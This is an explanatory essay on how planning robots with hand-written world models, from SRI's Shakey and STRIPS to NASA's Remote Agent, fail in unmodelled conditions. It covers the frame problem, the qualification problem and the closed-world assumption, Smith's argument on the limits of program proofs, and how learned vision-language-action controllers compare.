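# How robots with hand-specified world models fail in unmodelled conditions, and whether learned controllers do better

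## What a hand-specified world model is and how conditions can fall outside it

A hand-specified world model is a description, written by people, of objects, states and the effects of actions, which a robot uses to decide what to do. Planning robots have used such models since Shakey, a wheeled machine that the research institute SRI built in the late 1960s, and many robots still use one in some form. No such model covers everything, so sooner or later the robot meets an unmodelled condition, which is a state of the world or an effect of an action that its model cannot represent or wrongly rules out. The resulting failures range from harmless ones to ones that injure people. Over the past decade, engineers have increasingly trained robots on data instead of specifying their behaviour by hand, which raises the question of whether learned controllers cope better with conditions that nobody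 foresaw.

### Fetching a book

*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at Brown University, uses the instruction "bring the red book on the table to the sofa" as a running example. A hand-specified model for this errand contains objects (a book, a table and a sofa), predicates and actions. Predicates are statements about the objects that are either true or false, such as on(book, table) or holding(book). Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot may use it, and effects, which are an "add list" of facts that become true and a "delete list" of facts that stop being true. For example, picking up the book might require that the book is on the table, that the robot is near it and that the gripper is empty. The action adds holding(book) and deletes on(book, table) and the fact that the gripper is empty.

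If $s$ is the set of facts that are true now, the model's prediction for the state after action $A$ is

$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{Del}(A)) \cup \mathrm{Add}(A).$$

The predicted state is the current state with the facts on the delete list removed, those on the add list added and everything else unchanged. A planner, the program that searches for a course of action, chains these predictions together until it finds a sequence of actions whose last state satisfies the goal. Here that sequence is to approach the table, pick up the book, approach the sofa and put the book down. If the owner asks for a vase as well, the planner can use the same actions with different objects, and nobody has to write a new procedure. That reuse is much of the appeal of written models, which people can also read and check line by line.

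The robot still has to turn the plan into movement. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes the usual loop as sense, understand, decide and act. A camera records the room, perception software turns the image into facts such as on(book, table), and the planner picks the next action. The robot then needs a grasp and a collision-free path for the arm before low-level controllers can move it. If no such path exists, the plan may have to change.

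Converting an image into facts loses a lot of detail. The fact on(book, table) is true whether the book lies at the near edge of the table or the far one. The difference usually doesn't matter, but it matters a lot if the far edge is out of reach and the model has no predicate for reach. Quartey notes that a correct plan is correct relative to the model, which may not correctly predict how the real arm and book behave.

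*Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a home robot whose job is to heat a chicken burger. The robot must know where the burger is, whether it is chicken, and how much time the "+" button adds on this particular microwave. The paper regards gaps in a robot's knowledge of locations, attributes, and the effects of an action on a specific object as inevitable in an ordinary home. *Explicit World Models for Reliable Human-Robot Collaboration* (Kwok, Fernando and colleagues, 2026) argues for giving robots explicit world models, but concedes that most symbolic systems depend heavily on handcrafting and do not scale to the complexity of real settings.

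### Distribution shift when nobody trained anything

In machine learning, distribution shift means that the data a system receives in use differ statistically from its training data. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that was trained on daytime images and then has to work at night. A robot programmed entirely by hand has no training data for new conditions to differ from. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that engineers have solved many robotics tasks this way, without learning.

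In a robot with a hand-specified world model, the designers' assumptions take the place of training data. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) write in *Introduction to open-world AI* that a system has difficulty when conditions violate its designer's implicit or explicit assumptions or lie outside the scope of its training data. Distribution shift in this broad sense is a difference between the conditions that engineers designed or trained a system for and those it meets in use.

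Safety engineers write down some of the assumptions in an operational design domain, which states the environment in which the safety claims hold, for instance a maximum density of fog. If the fog is thicker than that, the claims no longer apply. Engineers leave other assumptions unwritten because they seem too obvious, such as that the floor will bear the robot's weight.

A system can also fail inside its design domain. Hodge and colleagues imagine a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A rare European sign is inside its domain, unlike a Chinese one, but the detector may never have learned it because too few training images showed it. Hand-specified models can have the same kind of gap. A manufacturer may promise that a robot works in any European home even though its model has no entry for a glass door.

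A machine that acts can face several kinds of shift. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates changes in the starting state, in the observations, in how the world responds to actions and in the reward. The book may start out under a newspaper, evening sun may wash out its colour, or its wet cover may slip through the gripper. The reward changes if the owner now cares more about the cat asleep on the sofa than about the book. The fault then lies in the goal, and even a perfect model of the room would not fix it.

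### Five types of failure

Most of the ways in which a model can mislead a robot fall under five headings.

- Missing category: the thing encountered fits none of the kinds the system can represent. In the Planning Domain Definition Language, the standard notation for such models, a list of types defines which categories of object can exist, as *PDDL-ART* (2026) explains. A robot whose types are furniture, crockery and books must file a sleeping cat under one of them or leave it out.
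- False default: the system fills a gap in its knowledge with an assumption that is wrong here. Planners commonly treat any fact absent from the list as false, so a robot whose camera missed a wine glass will swing its arm through the space where the glass stands.
- Stale belief: the system acts on a fact that has ceased to hold, or drops one that still holds. The robot reaches for a book that somebody took away a minute ago.
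- Unmodelled dynamics: the machine or its surroundings move in ways the model's equations leave out. A heavy book swings in the gripper and pulls the arm off the path that the controller computed for an empty hand.
- Wrong recovery: the system notices a problem, and its fixed response makes matters worse. A two-legged robot detects a fault, cuts the power to its motors and falls on the person next to it.

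These types overlap. The missed wine glass is a false default in the planner, but it is also a missing category if the perception software has no label for glassware. A robot can also make its own beliefs stale, since moving a book makes its earlier map out of date.

Any of these can also be a silent failure, in which the system carries on without detecting that its model is wrong. Xiao and colleagues use the term for cases where a robot keeps executing a plan despite having predicted an attribute or an effect incorrectly. A robot that has recorded a beef burger as chicken will heat it, serve it and mark the job as done.

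The standard defence is execution monitoring, checking during action whether the world is changing as the plan predicted. The check has to look at the outcome because, as Quartey points out, a command to close the gripper is not sufficient evidence that the robot holds the book. A monitor that compares facts with predictions can only check facts for which the model has predicates, so it may confirm holding(book) while the robot's elbow is knocking a vase off the shelf.

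### Failing at a task and causing harm

A robot can fail at its task without hurting anyone, as when it leaves the book on the table. It can also injure someone while doing what it was asked. *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but not onto someone's hand. The arm's motion could be the same in both cases.

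Stopping, the most common fixed response to trouble, is safer in a factory than on a motorway. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) describes industrial robots as working in guarded cells, away from people. If an arm halts there, the factory loses some output, whereas a car that halts in a live motorway lane endangers its passengers and the drivers behind it.

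An automated vehicle that cannot finish a trip should end up in what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". According to a commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), a stop in an active lane can qualify if the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, because no driving system could have reached the shoulder. If a collision with a deer has knocked out the sensors, the commentary counts the same stop as a failure of the driving system. The stop may be the best this system can manage, but the car itself could have reached the shoulder. That seems the right standard, since a poorly designed system would otherwise pass by being unable to do better.

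According to *Beyond the Collision*, a trade article in Machine Design, cutting power to a walking humanoid can cause a fall more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. The humanoids in Prather and Keller's survey weigh 66 kg on average, and most existing robot standards assume machines that stay upright without active balancing. In mid-2026, the safety standard for balancing industrial robots from ISO, the international standards body, was still a committee draft.

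Experiments on robots mostly count completed tasks, which doesn't measure how dangerous a failure is. A robot that freezes in every unfamiliar situation scores zero on such a test, whether it is in a building, where freezing might be safe, or on a road, where it might be dangerous.

### Learned controllers and mixed machines

A learned controller is a program that maps sensor readings to actions using a mapping learned by fitting data or by trial and error. To teach the book errand by demonstration, a person steers the robot through it many times while a computer records the camera images and motor commands. Training then adjusts a neural network until it produces similar commands for similar images. Nobody writes a list of objects or preconditions. Quartey describes a known weakness, which is that small errors carry the robot into situations the demonstrations hardly cover, where its next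 commands are likely to be worse.

The most ambitious learned controllers are vision-language-action models, large neural networks that take camera images and a spoken or written instruction and output robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys them. Developers start with a network already trained on images and text from the web, which can to some extent match a phrase like "red book" to the object it refers to. They then train it further on robot data, using 970,000 recorded episodes for OpenVLA and about 10,000 hours for π0. Some designs use a single network to turn images into movements, while others pair a slow network that interprets the scene with a fast one that moves the arm.

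Most of these models receive only the current moment as input, so they can hardly act on outdated information about where the book was a minute ago. But they can have the opposite problem and lose track of the book once a box hides it.

A learned world model, by contrast, is a neural network trained to predict what will happen next, which a robot can use for planning. In *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compare it to the way a person anticipates the weight of a cup before touching it. A robot with such a model can propose several grasps, predict the result of each and choose the best, whereas a purely reactive vision-language-action model goes straight from image to movement without comparing options. Wang and colleagues warn that a prediction can look realistic and still fail to capture what the robot's own actions will do.

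Most deployed machines, including robotaxis, combine hand-written and learned parts. *VoxelSBFL* (2026) describes how, even in a robot that runs on a vision-language-action model, a separate low-level control system translates the model's output into joint movements. A planner with hand-written actions can use a learned skill for grasping. Xiao and colleagues use a language model to propose missing facts to a classical planner, so part of the planner's "written" model comes from a learned model.

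Blame is hard to assign in machines that combine learned and written parts. In the wine glass accident, a learned detector missed the glass, and a written rule treated anything undetected as absent. Either a better detector or a more cautious rule would have prevented the accident. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that roboticists should judge the competence of the whole system in unfamiliar conditions. That is sensible engineering advice, but it does not settle whether the written or the learned parts are weaker.

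### What each kind of evidence can show

Laboratory reports on planning robots help explain how failures happen, because the model is text and a reader can often trace a failure to a particular line. But the robots worked in tidy rooms, and the people who built them usually wrote the reports. A theoretical proof covers every case its assumptions allow, but no others, and only tests can establish whether those assumptions hold in a given kitchen or on a given road. Critics of written models built working robots without them, which proves that some tasks need no such model but leaves open how the same designs would manage the book errand.

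Accident investigators can reconstruct an event in detail and sometimes identify the design assumption that failed. But they see only the events that somebody thought worth investigating, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from their reports. Fleet records do provide failure rates, but only for the machine as a whole. Those rates hold only for the places, weather and traffic in which the fleet drove, and *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that these limits are part of the claim.

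Controlled experiments come closest to showing cause, because the experimenter changes one condition and holds the others still. But they can only test changes that someone has thought of. Holder and colleagues report that the designers of a system have often been its evaluators too, in which case they already know what the test will change. Standard benchmarks can also mislead. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some vision-language-action models with near-perfect scores fail after small changes to the scene.

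## Shakey and later planning robots: the laboratory record

SRI worked on Shakey from 1966 to 1972. The robot was an electronics rack on wheels, with a television camera and a rangefinder on top and touch sensors called cat whiskers around the edge. It had a bar for pushing boxes but no arm. A mainframe computer controlled it by radio.

The first complete version of Shakey, finished in 1969, turned each plan straight into motor commands and never checked the results. *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute* (Raphael, 1972) reported that a long plan therefore had virtually no chance of success, even if it was essentially correct, because one small error anywhere ruined every step after it. For the second version, finished in 1971, SRI kept the vehicle and rewrote nearly all the software. Most modern planners still use that version's rule format or a derivative of it, according to *Shakey*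 (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017).

### The model, the planner and the monitor

*Research and Applications*, by Raphael, Duda and colleagues, prints the second version's entire starting model, a set of 170 statements in formal logic. AT(ROBOT, 7, 5) gives the robot's position in feet, and INROOM(BOX1, RCLK) means that the first box is in the room with the wall clock. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) lists the model's five classes of entity as doors, wall faces, rooms, objects and the robot. Route planning treats every object as a circle.

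GOTHRUDR(DX, RX, RY) is the operator for going through door DX from the robot's current room, RX, into the next room, RY. In the lists below, "any" matches every value.

- Preconditions: NEXTTO(ROBOT, DX), INROOM(ROBOT, RX), JOINSROOMS(DX, RX, RY), UNBLOCKED(DX, RX) and UNBLOCKED(DX, RY).
- Delete list: AT(ROBOT, any, any), NEXTTO(ROBOT, any) and INROOM(ROBOT, any).
- Add list: INROOM(ROBOT, RY) and NEXTTO(ROBOT, DX).

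The robot must be beside the door, in a room that the door connects to the next one, and nothing may block the door on either side. Afterwards the robot is in the new room and still beside the door, and the model no longer holds the robot's old coordinates. The operator includes nothing about the width of the doorway or the state of the floor. UNBLOCKED covers obstructing objects such as boxes, and the model has no class for people.

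The STRIPS planner works backwards from the goal. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) illustrates this with a robot in room 1 that must fetch a box from room 2. STRIPS first tries to prove from the model that the box is already in room 1. When the proof fails, it looks for an operator whose add list would let the proof continue, and finds the one for pushing a box through a door. That operator requires the robot to be in room 2, so STRIPS makes this a new goal and achieves it with the operator for going through a door. In the finished plan, the robot goes through the door to room 2, then pushes the box through it into room 1.

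PLANEX, the program that monitored execution, decides after every action what to do next. It uses what SRI called kernels. The kernel for step $i$ is the set of facts that must hold for the plan to succeed from that step onwards. For a plan of $n$ steps,

$$K_i = P_i \cup (K_{i+1} \setminus \mathrm{Add}(A_i)),$$

where $P_i$ is the set of facts needed to prove the preconditions of action $A_i$, and $K_{n+1}$ is the set of facts needed to prove the goal. Each kernel thus contains what the next action needs, plus whatever later steps need that the action won't itself supply. PLANEX checks the kernels from last to first and carries out the action belonging to the first one that holds. It therefore skips steps that luck has made unnecessary and repeats steps that didn't work. If no kernel holds, it asks STRIPS for a new plan.

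*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes an anticipated run in which the robot must push three boxes together using a model with three errors. The model puts one box in the wrong place, omits another and shows a closed door as open. The robot bumps into the omitted box, backs off, photographs it and adds it to the model. It then drives to where the misplaced box should be, touches nothing, and uses the camera to correct its position in the model. The corrected model shows the box already next to its neighbour, so PLANEX drops the step of pushing it there. At the closed door no kernel holds, so STRIPS plans a detour through a third room.

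This is a capable design for 1971, but the robot discovers all three errors only by driving to the spot and touching or photographing something. PLANEX tests its kernels against the model and has no independent view of the room. If no action routine detects a change, the kernel still appears to hold and the robot carries on, which is a silent failure. PLANEX also monitors only the effects that matter to the task, which Nilsson's collection of SRI reports describes as a feature. This saves computation but can let more damage go unnoticed, like the vase knocked off the shelf during the book errand.

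SRI gave more attention to errors that the robot's own movements cause. The model includes an estimate of the error in the robot's position, which grows with every move. When this estimate exceeds a set tolerance, the camera photographs a landmark such as a doorjamb and the software corrects the position. The action routines update basic facts such as location, and the system deletes any derived fact whose supporting basic facts are no longer in the model. Both measures guard against outdated information, but neither helps if a person moves a box while the robot is in another room.

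The SRI team also found one mistake by inspection, while working out how to reuse stored plans. A plan with two pushes could end with the same box in two places at once. The team traced the error to the way STRIPS applied its delete lists, and added a condition that the two pushes must move different boxes.

### Rooms built to fit the model

The project's engineers described Shakey's surroundings as "real, but contrived". Nilsson reprints the details from an account of the first version. The objects were specially made rectangular blocks and wedges, unmarked and uniformly painted red, grey or white. The engineers first used black paint for contrast, but the rangefinder needed reflected light. Red paint reflected enough light and still looked dark to the camera. They chose floor tiles without detectable markings. Evenly spaced fluorescent lights and pale walls and floors nearly eliminated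 shadows and kept the brightest illumination in the computer room to about two and a half times the dimmest. A dark moulding marked the foot of each wall.

Kuipers and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the robot, explain that the team designed these rooms around Shakey's weak sensors. The dark baseboards, for instance, gave the camera a line to measure from when it corrected the robot's position. This was a reasonable way to study planning before computer vision worked, though Rodney Brooks later criticized the whole approach for it.

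Because SRI had prepared the rooms, they contained very little that could fall outside the model. A patterned rug might have caused errors in the vision software, a glass panel might have caused errors in the rangefinder, and the robot could not have climbed stairs on its wheels. SRI had excluded all such things, so the record contains few unmodelled conditions apart from those the experimenters introduced on purpose.

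### The box in the doorway

Raphael and colleagues report the best-known deliberate surprise. Shakey starts in one of seven rooms, and an experimenter types an instruction to use Box 2 to block the door between the computer room and the clock room from the clock room's side. STRIPS plans a route through a room called the mystery room to the clock room, where Box 2 stands.

STRIPS stores the plan in general form, with variables in place of particular doors and rooms. In this plan, the robot goes to a door, passes through it, goes to a second door, passes through that and pushes a box in front of a third. PLANEX fills in the particular names and starts executing the plan.

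1. Shakey goes to the door of the mystery room. The model marks this room's contents as unknown, so a camera routine checks the way ahead, finds it clear, and the robot drives in.
2. The experimenters put a box in front of the door to the clock room. The model has no record of it and lists the door as unblocked.
3. The camera routine runs again and finds the path blocked. A second routine measures the object's size and position, names it BOX3 and adds it to the model, along with the fact that it blocks the door.
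4. The second routine also records BOX3 as pushable. Nothing has tested this, and Raphael and colleagues themselves call the assumption perhaps optimistic.
5. PLANEX looks for other doors and rooms that fit the same general plan. It finds a route through the computer room, and Shakey enters the clock room by the very door it has to block.
6. Shakey pushes Box 2 around another box and up against the door.

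The entry in step 4 is a false default. It does not affect the first task, because the robot goes around BOX3. The second task is to clear the door that BOX3 blocks. The operator for unblocking a door has PUSHABLE as a precondition, so the whole second plan depends on that default.

The system was also inconsistent about which objects it treated as pushable. The starting model lists Box 1 and Box 2 as pushable but has no such entry for the slightly larger Box 0. STRIPS must prove a precondition before using an operator, so without that entry it will never plan to push Box 0, even though SRI's staff had placed and measured it. It could, however, plan to push an object that the robot had just seen for the first time.

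If BOX3 had been bolted to the floor, the robot would at least have detected the resistance, because hard pressure on the push bar triggered a reflex that stopped the robot and backed it away six inches. But if the action routine had then left PUSHABLE(BOX3) in the model, PLANEX would have found the conditions for pushing still satisfied and tried again. Repeated pushing would be more dangerous for a person than for a box, yet a person standing in the doorway would at best have entered the model as another object, marked pushable by default.

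The box's location also matters, because Shakey's model marked the mystery room as the only place where the robot could meet a new object, and the camera checks depended on that entry. In a room marked as known, Shakey might have found the box only by running into it. Raphael mentions that the software could handle this case by having the robot back up, record the object and plan a way around it. The experiment therefore shows Shakey recovering after it met a new object, but only in the room where the designers had told it to expect one.

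### What SRI ran

Raphael and colleagues wrote their account before the experiments took place, and it describes the planned experiments and their expected results. Nilsson, who had worked on the project, added a note in 1984 that SRI later carried them out and filmed them. Hart, Fikes and colleagues (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also confirm the main sequence. They describe a film, Stanford Research Institute's *Shakey* (1972), in which the robot enters a second room on its way to a third, finds a box blocking the doorway and reaches the third room through a fourth.

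So Shakey did make the detour, but the evidence that it then pushed BOX3 away is weaker, since it rests on Nilsson's general note that SRI carried out the planned experiments. Hart and colleagues do not report how many attempts the filmed run took or how often the robot failed. Moravec (1998), in *Shakey the robot*, wrote that on a very good day the machine could form and execute such plans over a period of hours, which suggests that it did worse on other days.

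Other results from the same year concern planning more than acting. Hart and colleagues report a 19-step plan for collecting three boxes from three rooms, and they measured computing time and the size of the planner's search on five problems. Two of the five plans include opening a door, which Hart and colleagues call a fictitious action because Shakey had no routine for it, so the robot could not have carried out those plans.

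### The Stanford Cart

Hans Moravec wrote a program in the 1970s to drive the Stanford Cart, a remote-controlled vehicle with a television camera. Its model of the world was much simpler than Shakey's. The program picked out distinctive points in the camera images, estimated their distance by comparing views from several positions, and steered around clusters of points, which it treated as obstacles. It didn't need a list of rooms or boxes, but it assumed that the points it tracked did not move.

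In his 1980 doctoral thesis, Moravec reported that the Cart moved about a metre at a time, then stopped for ten to fifteen minutes while the computer worked. Indoors it completed several 20-metre courses, each taking about five hours and requiring three or four swerves. In an outdoor run it avoided two obstacles and hit a third. Moravec blamed harsh light, which gave poor pictures, and shadows that moved while the Cart crept forward.

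Moving shadows left the Cart's model of the scene out of date. The edge of a shadow is a distinctive point in an image, and the sun moves it across the ground over several hours. SRI's lighting had nearly removed shadows from Shakey's rooms, and the Cart's failure shows how much Shakey benefited from that. It also shows that a robot without a catalogue of objects can still fail because of an assumption built into its program, in this case that the scene does not move.

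### Remote Agent

Kuipers and colleagues count NASA's Remote Agent among the later systems with a layered design like Shakey's. This software controlled the Deep Space 1 spacecraft for parts of several days in May 1999. One part planned activities, another carried them out, and a third diagnosed faults. The diagnostic part used a written model of how each spacecraft component behaves when it works and how it can fail. By comparing commands and sensor readings with the model, the software inferred which component had most likely failed and looked for a way around the fault.

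Engineers tested the software in flight by simulating faults that its model included. When a camera would not switch off, the software made a new plan that allowed for the camera staying on. It also reactivated an electronics unit that had stopped responding, ignored a sensor that gave a false reading, and, when a thruster was stuck shut, switched to a control mode that didn't need it.

The real fault came on the second day, when the plan required the ion engine to stop and the command never went out. Two processes in the executive, the part that carried out plans, were each waiting for the other because of a timing error so unlikely that ground tests had not revealed it. The model described switches, valves and sensors but had no category for the program that was running it. People on the ground noticed the problem and halted the experiment, and a shorter second run a few days later met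 the remaining objectives.

In 1997, NASA researchers examined part of the executive with a model checker, a program that explores the possible orders in which parallel processes can run. They found five errors, including one of the same kind as the error that later occurred in flight, but the code responsible for the in-flight error was in a part they had not examined. Shakey's designers had found their two-places error by similar scrutiny, so inspection can catch errors in written software if it covers the faulty code.

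### Slow machines and empty rooms

Kuipers and colleagues estimate that Shakey probably travelled less than one kilometre in its working life. Even if it never hurt anyone, that distance is too short to establish that it was safe. By a standard statistical rule, the 95% upper limit on an accident rate is about three divided by the distance covered without an accident, so one kilometre without an injury rules out only rates above roughly three injuries per kilometre. A robot far too dangerous for any public building could easily have had the same record.

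Low speed also hid the consequences of mistakes. Shakey could discover an unknown object by bumping into it, and the Cart's collision outdoors ended a test run. Both robots could stop indefinitely without creating a hazard. Shakey's fixed six-inch retreat was harmless in an empty room, but it could have been the wrong recovery if a child had been behind the robot and the rear touch sensor had not stopped it in time. Nobody was near Deep Space 1, and a ground team was ready to take over.

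The demonstrations show that a robot with a written model can detect some errors, repair the model and still finish the job, which Shakey's first version could hardly ever do. But they can't show how often an assumption like the one about BOX3 would be wrong in a busy corridor, because SRI never put the robot in one. Raphael describes the test environment as static, with the robot as its only active element. Hart and colleagues wanted the next system to be able to work where people and other "agents of change" are present. The project ended in 1972, when the funding climate changed.

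## Why a written description of the world cannot list every condition

SRI could keep Shakey's rooms simple, but nobody can do that for a home or a street. Munson (1971), in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, assumed that a robot's software cannot fully model its environment, and concluded that the robot must check whether its plan is working. Munson's formalism separates the world from its description, which makes it easier to see where the description is wrong.

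### The world, the model and the link between them

Let $W$ be the set of possible states of the world and $M$ the set of states that the robot's model can represent. A modelling relation $R$ links each world state to its description in the model. A physical action $Q$, such as closing a gripper on a book, turns one world state into another. The corresponding operator $O$ is the model's written prediction of the result, and it turns one model state into another.

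The model is faithful if $O$ equals $Q$ translated through $R$. If every world state $w$ has exactly one description $R(w)$, this means

$$O(R(w)) = R(Q(w)) \quad \text{for every } w.$$

Describing the world and then applying the operator should give the same answer as acting first and describing the result afterwards.

This condition is hard to meet because many world states share one description. For example, on(book, table) describes both a book within reach and one at the far edge of the table, so an operator that predicts a single result will be wrong about at least one of them. A predicate for reach would separate these two cases, but it would not distinguish a dry cover from a wet one, or a loose book from one that is glued down. The condition holds only when every difference that affects the outcome has its own predicate.

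Engineers leave some details out of a world model on purpose, because a planner that considered everything would be too slow, and leave out others because they don't know about them. The model is also incomplete or inaccurate because sensors have errors and cover only part of the surroundings, things change outside the robot's view, and a computer has to round continuous quantities such as position. Better sensors and faster computers would help with most of these problems, but they can't add a condition to the model that nobody has thought of.

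### Ten rolls of one metre

Some gaps between model and world are manageable. Suppose that when the software commands a roll of $x$ metres, the robot covers $0.98x$ on average, with a standard deviation of $0.04x$. The operator in the model simply adds $x$ to the robot's position. After ten independent rolls of one metre, the model puts the robot at 10 m, while its average true position is 9.8 m. The model therefore overstates progress by 0.2 m on average, and the spread around that average is

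$$0.04 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 0.13 \text{ m}.$$

Engineers can plan for this error. They can remove the average shortfall by commanding slightly longer rolls. The remaining random error grows only with the square root of the number of rolls, and after $n$ rolls it is within about $0.08\sqrt{n}$ metres 95% of the time. If the task tolerates an error of 0.3 m, the robot should check its position against a landmark every 14 rolls. Shakey's growing error estimate worked on the same principle.

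The budget holds only if the rolls are independent. If a thick carpet shortens or lengthens all ten by the same proportion, the errors add up instead of partly cancelling, and the spread is 0.4 m, even though the measured figures for a single roll would still be correct.

Wheel slip is worse if the description omits it. Suppose a cleaner has left the floor wet, and each 1 m roll moves the robot only 0.5 m. After ten rolls it has travelled 5 m, but the model puts it at 10 m. By the dry-floor statistics, a half-metre roll is 12 standard deviations below the average, which makes it practically impossible. The software's estimate of its own error is therefore still 0.13 m, too small to trigger a search for a landmark. This is a silent failure caused by unmodelled dynamics. Engineers who know about the slip can measure it and add it to the budget, but until then more data from dry floors only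 makes the wrong estimate more precise.

### The frame problem, the qualification problem and the closed-world assumption

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, the problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged. In ordinary logic, a robot moving a book doesn't imply that the sofa is still red. Someone has to write a rule for that, and a model with 20 actions and 100 facts could need up to 2,000 such rules. STRIPS avoids them by assuming that an action changes only the facts listed in its effects.

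Assuming that an action changes only what its description lists takes little work and is usually right, but every side effect the engineers forget leaves an error in the model. Suppose a robot carries a tray with a cup on it from the living room to the kitchen. The action's description updates the tray's location. If the engineers forgot to link the tray to the things on it, the robot's own action makes the model wrong, because the model still places the cup in the living room.

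McCarthy's qualification problem concerns the conditions an action needs in order to work. A robot can usually pick up a book if the book is within reach and the gripper is empty, but the attempt can fail if the book is glued to the table, its cover is greasy, a cat is asleep on it, or it is really a painted block of concrete. Engineers could write down any one of these conditions, but they could never list them all. Even an incomplete list could be too long to use, because the robot would spend most of its time checking every item before each movement.

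The rule behind the missed wine glass is the closed-world assumption, which Raymond Reiter named in 1978. It treats whatever the system cannot derive as false. This works well for an airline timetable because the airline lists every flight, so if no Tuesday flight from Oslo to Lima appears, there isn't one. But a cleaning robot's map can leave out hazards. If the map shows one staircase, the planner concludes that there is nowhere else to fall, which is false once someone opens a cellar hatch in the hallway.

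The danger of this assumption depends partly on how the robot's rules are worded. A robot that may drive only where the model contains "safe floor here" stops when information is missing, while one that may drive wherever the model does not contain "drop here" keeps going. Engineers can choose the cautious wording for the few facts that matter most, but a robot that needed positive proof of everything would hardly ever move.

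### How far default reasoning helps

Researchers developed logics that allow rules with unlisted exceptions. In default reasoning, a system draws a conclusion unless it has evidence against it. McCarthy's version, circumscription, adds a predicate for abnormality:

$$\mathrm{Book}(x) \land \neg\mathrm{Ab}(x) \rightarrow \mathrm{Liftable}(x).$$

Suppose a rule in the model says that any book that is not abnormal can be lifted. The system considers only those interpretations of its facts in which as few things as possible are abnormal. With no information about book 7, it concludes that the robot can lift the book. If it is then told that the book is glued down, and the model has a rule that glued things are abnormal, it withdraws the conclusion. This is not possible in ordinary logic, where adding a fact never removes a conclusion.

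This is progress on the qualification problem. Engineers no longer have to write every exception into the rule, and a robot that has failed to lift book 7 can record it as abnormal even if its model has no term for glue. But the logic doesn't help the robot notice an exception before it acts. An unreported glued book looks the same as any other, so the robot applies the default until it tries to lift the book. A failed lift does little harm, but a robot that applies a default to a weak floor may not find out that the floor can't hold it until it falls.

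Circumscription, which minimizes abnormality, can also leave a prediction ambiguous. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed this in 1987 with a story in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a person. The intended conclusion is that the person dies. Circumscription equally permits a version in which the gun became unloaded without explanation during the wait, because each version contains one abnormal event. Later formalisms handle this example correctly.

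Another approach is to have the planner state its assumptions explicitly. *Robot task planning and explanation in open and uncertain worlds*, by Hanheide, Göbelbecker and colleagues, describes Dora, a mobile robot that has to find a magazine in an unfamiliar office building. At first its map contains neither a magazine nor a room where one might be. The planner assumes that an unexplored opening leads to a meeting room (probability 0.30) and that a meeting room contains a magazine (0.80), which gives the plan a probability of about 0.24. When Dora reaches the opening and finds no new room, the plan is no longer valid and the planner makes another.

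In the run Hanheide and colleagues describe, the robot Dora found a meeting room, then searched it and the office where it had started without finding the magazine. After declaring failure, the software looked for extra assumptions that would have made the failure predictable. It then planned to find a person and ask whether the room held a container with the magazine inside. STRIPS had no comparable way to check its own description of the world.

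Dora's planner can still revise only the assumptions that its designers marked as uncertain. It draws possible causes of failure from a library of diagnostic knowledge, which includes objects hidden inside containers. The plan gives every movement between places a probability of 1.00, so the marked assumptions don't cover a wet floor or a locked door. Planners of this kind handle missing objects and wrong guesses about rooms much better than Shakey's did, but the improvement is smaller for conditions that nobody thought to mark.

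### The moonrise alarm

Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher at Xerox and Stanford, argued in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that mathematical proof does not solve the problem of unlisted conditions, even though a theorem covers every case without anyone having to list the cases. He was addressing a conference on accidental nuclear war, at a time when the American military was spending millions of dollars on techniques for proving programs correct.

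Smith's main example is from 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officials who discussed the alarm noted that international tensions were fairly low, the system was new and the Soviet leader was in New York. Nobody launched a counter-attack. The radar had picked up its own signals reflected by the rising moon. The designers had not foreseen this, so the system had no category for the moon.

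The argument has five steps.

1. A computer acts on representations, which people formulate in terms of some model of the world.
2. Every model leaves things out. It has to, because a model that included everything would be useless.
3. Actions take place in the whole world. A drug pump injects a real patient, including everything about the patient that the model ignores.
4. A proof of correctness shows that any system obeying the program will satisfy the specification. But the program and the specification are both formal texts, written in terms of the same model.
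5. The proof therefore does not cover the relation between model and world, for which Smith thought no theory existed.

So a program with a flawless proof may still do something that nobody wanted. Smith proposed calling such proofs "proofs of relative consistency" instead of proofs of correctness. If the designers of the 1960 system had written a specification and proved that the program met it, they would probably have left the moon out of both the specification and the program.

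Smith also uses a much simpler case to show how easily a specification can miss its purpose. A program must split a number $C$ into factors $A$ and $B$ with $A \times B = C$. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification but is useless. The programmer rules out 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. Smith grants that attempting a proof is still worthwhile, because it forces people to spell out their model and often uncovers mistakes.

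For robots, Smith's remarks on feedback matter as much as the argument about proof. An industrial robot that reaches for a wheel on a conveyor belt can use its camera and force sensors to check whether its model of the wheel was right. Smith adds that learning from action this way requires adequate sensors, some capacity to revise the model, and the ability to survive small mistakes. A car at motorway speed often doesn't meet that last condition, although Shakey did.

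### Ladkin's reply

Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, accepts that requirements are the weak point but rejects the claim that a proof can never establish anything about the world. Some models are like a scale aeroplane in a wind tunnel, a separate object that resembles the real one only in certain respects. Other descriptions are true statements that omit some facts. "My jacket is red" is true even though it leaves out the jacket's size. In the same way, it can be true that a bowl holds five oranges, whatever else that description omits, so arithmetic about them is knowledge of the world.

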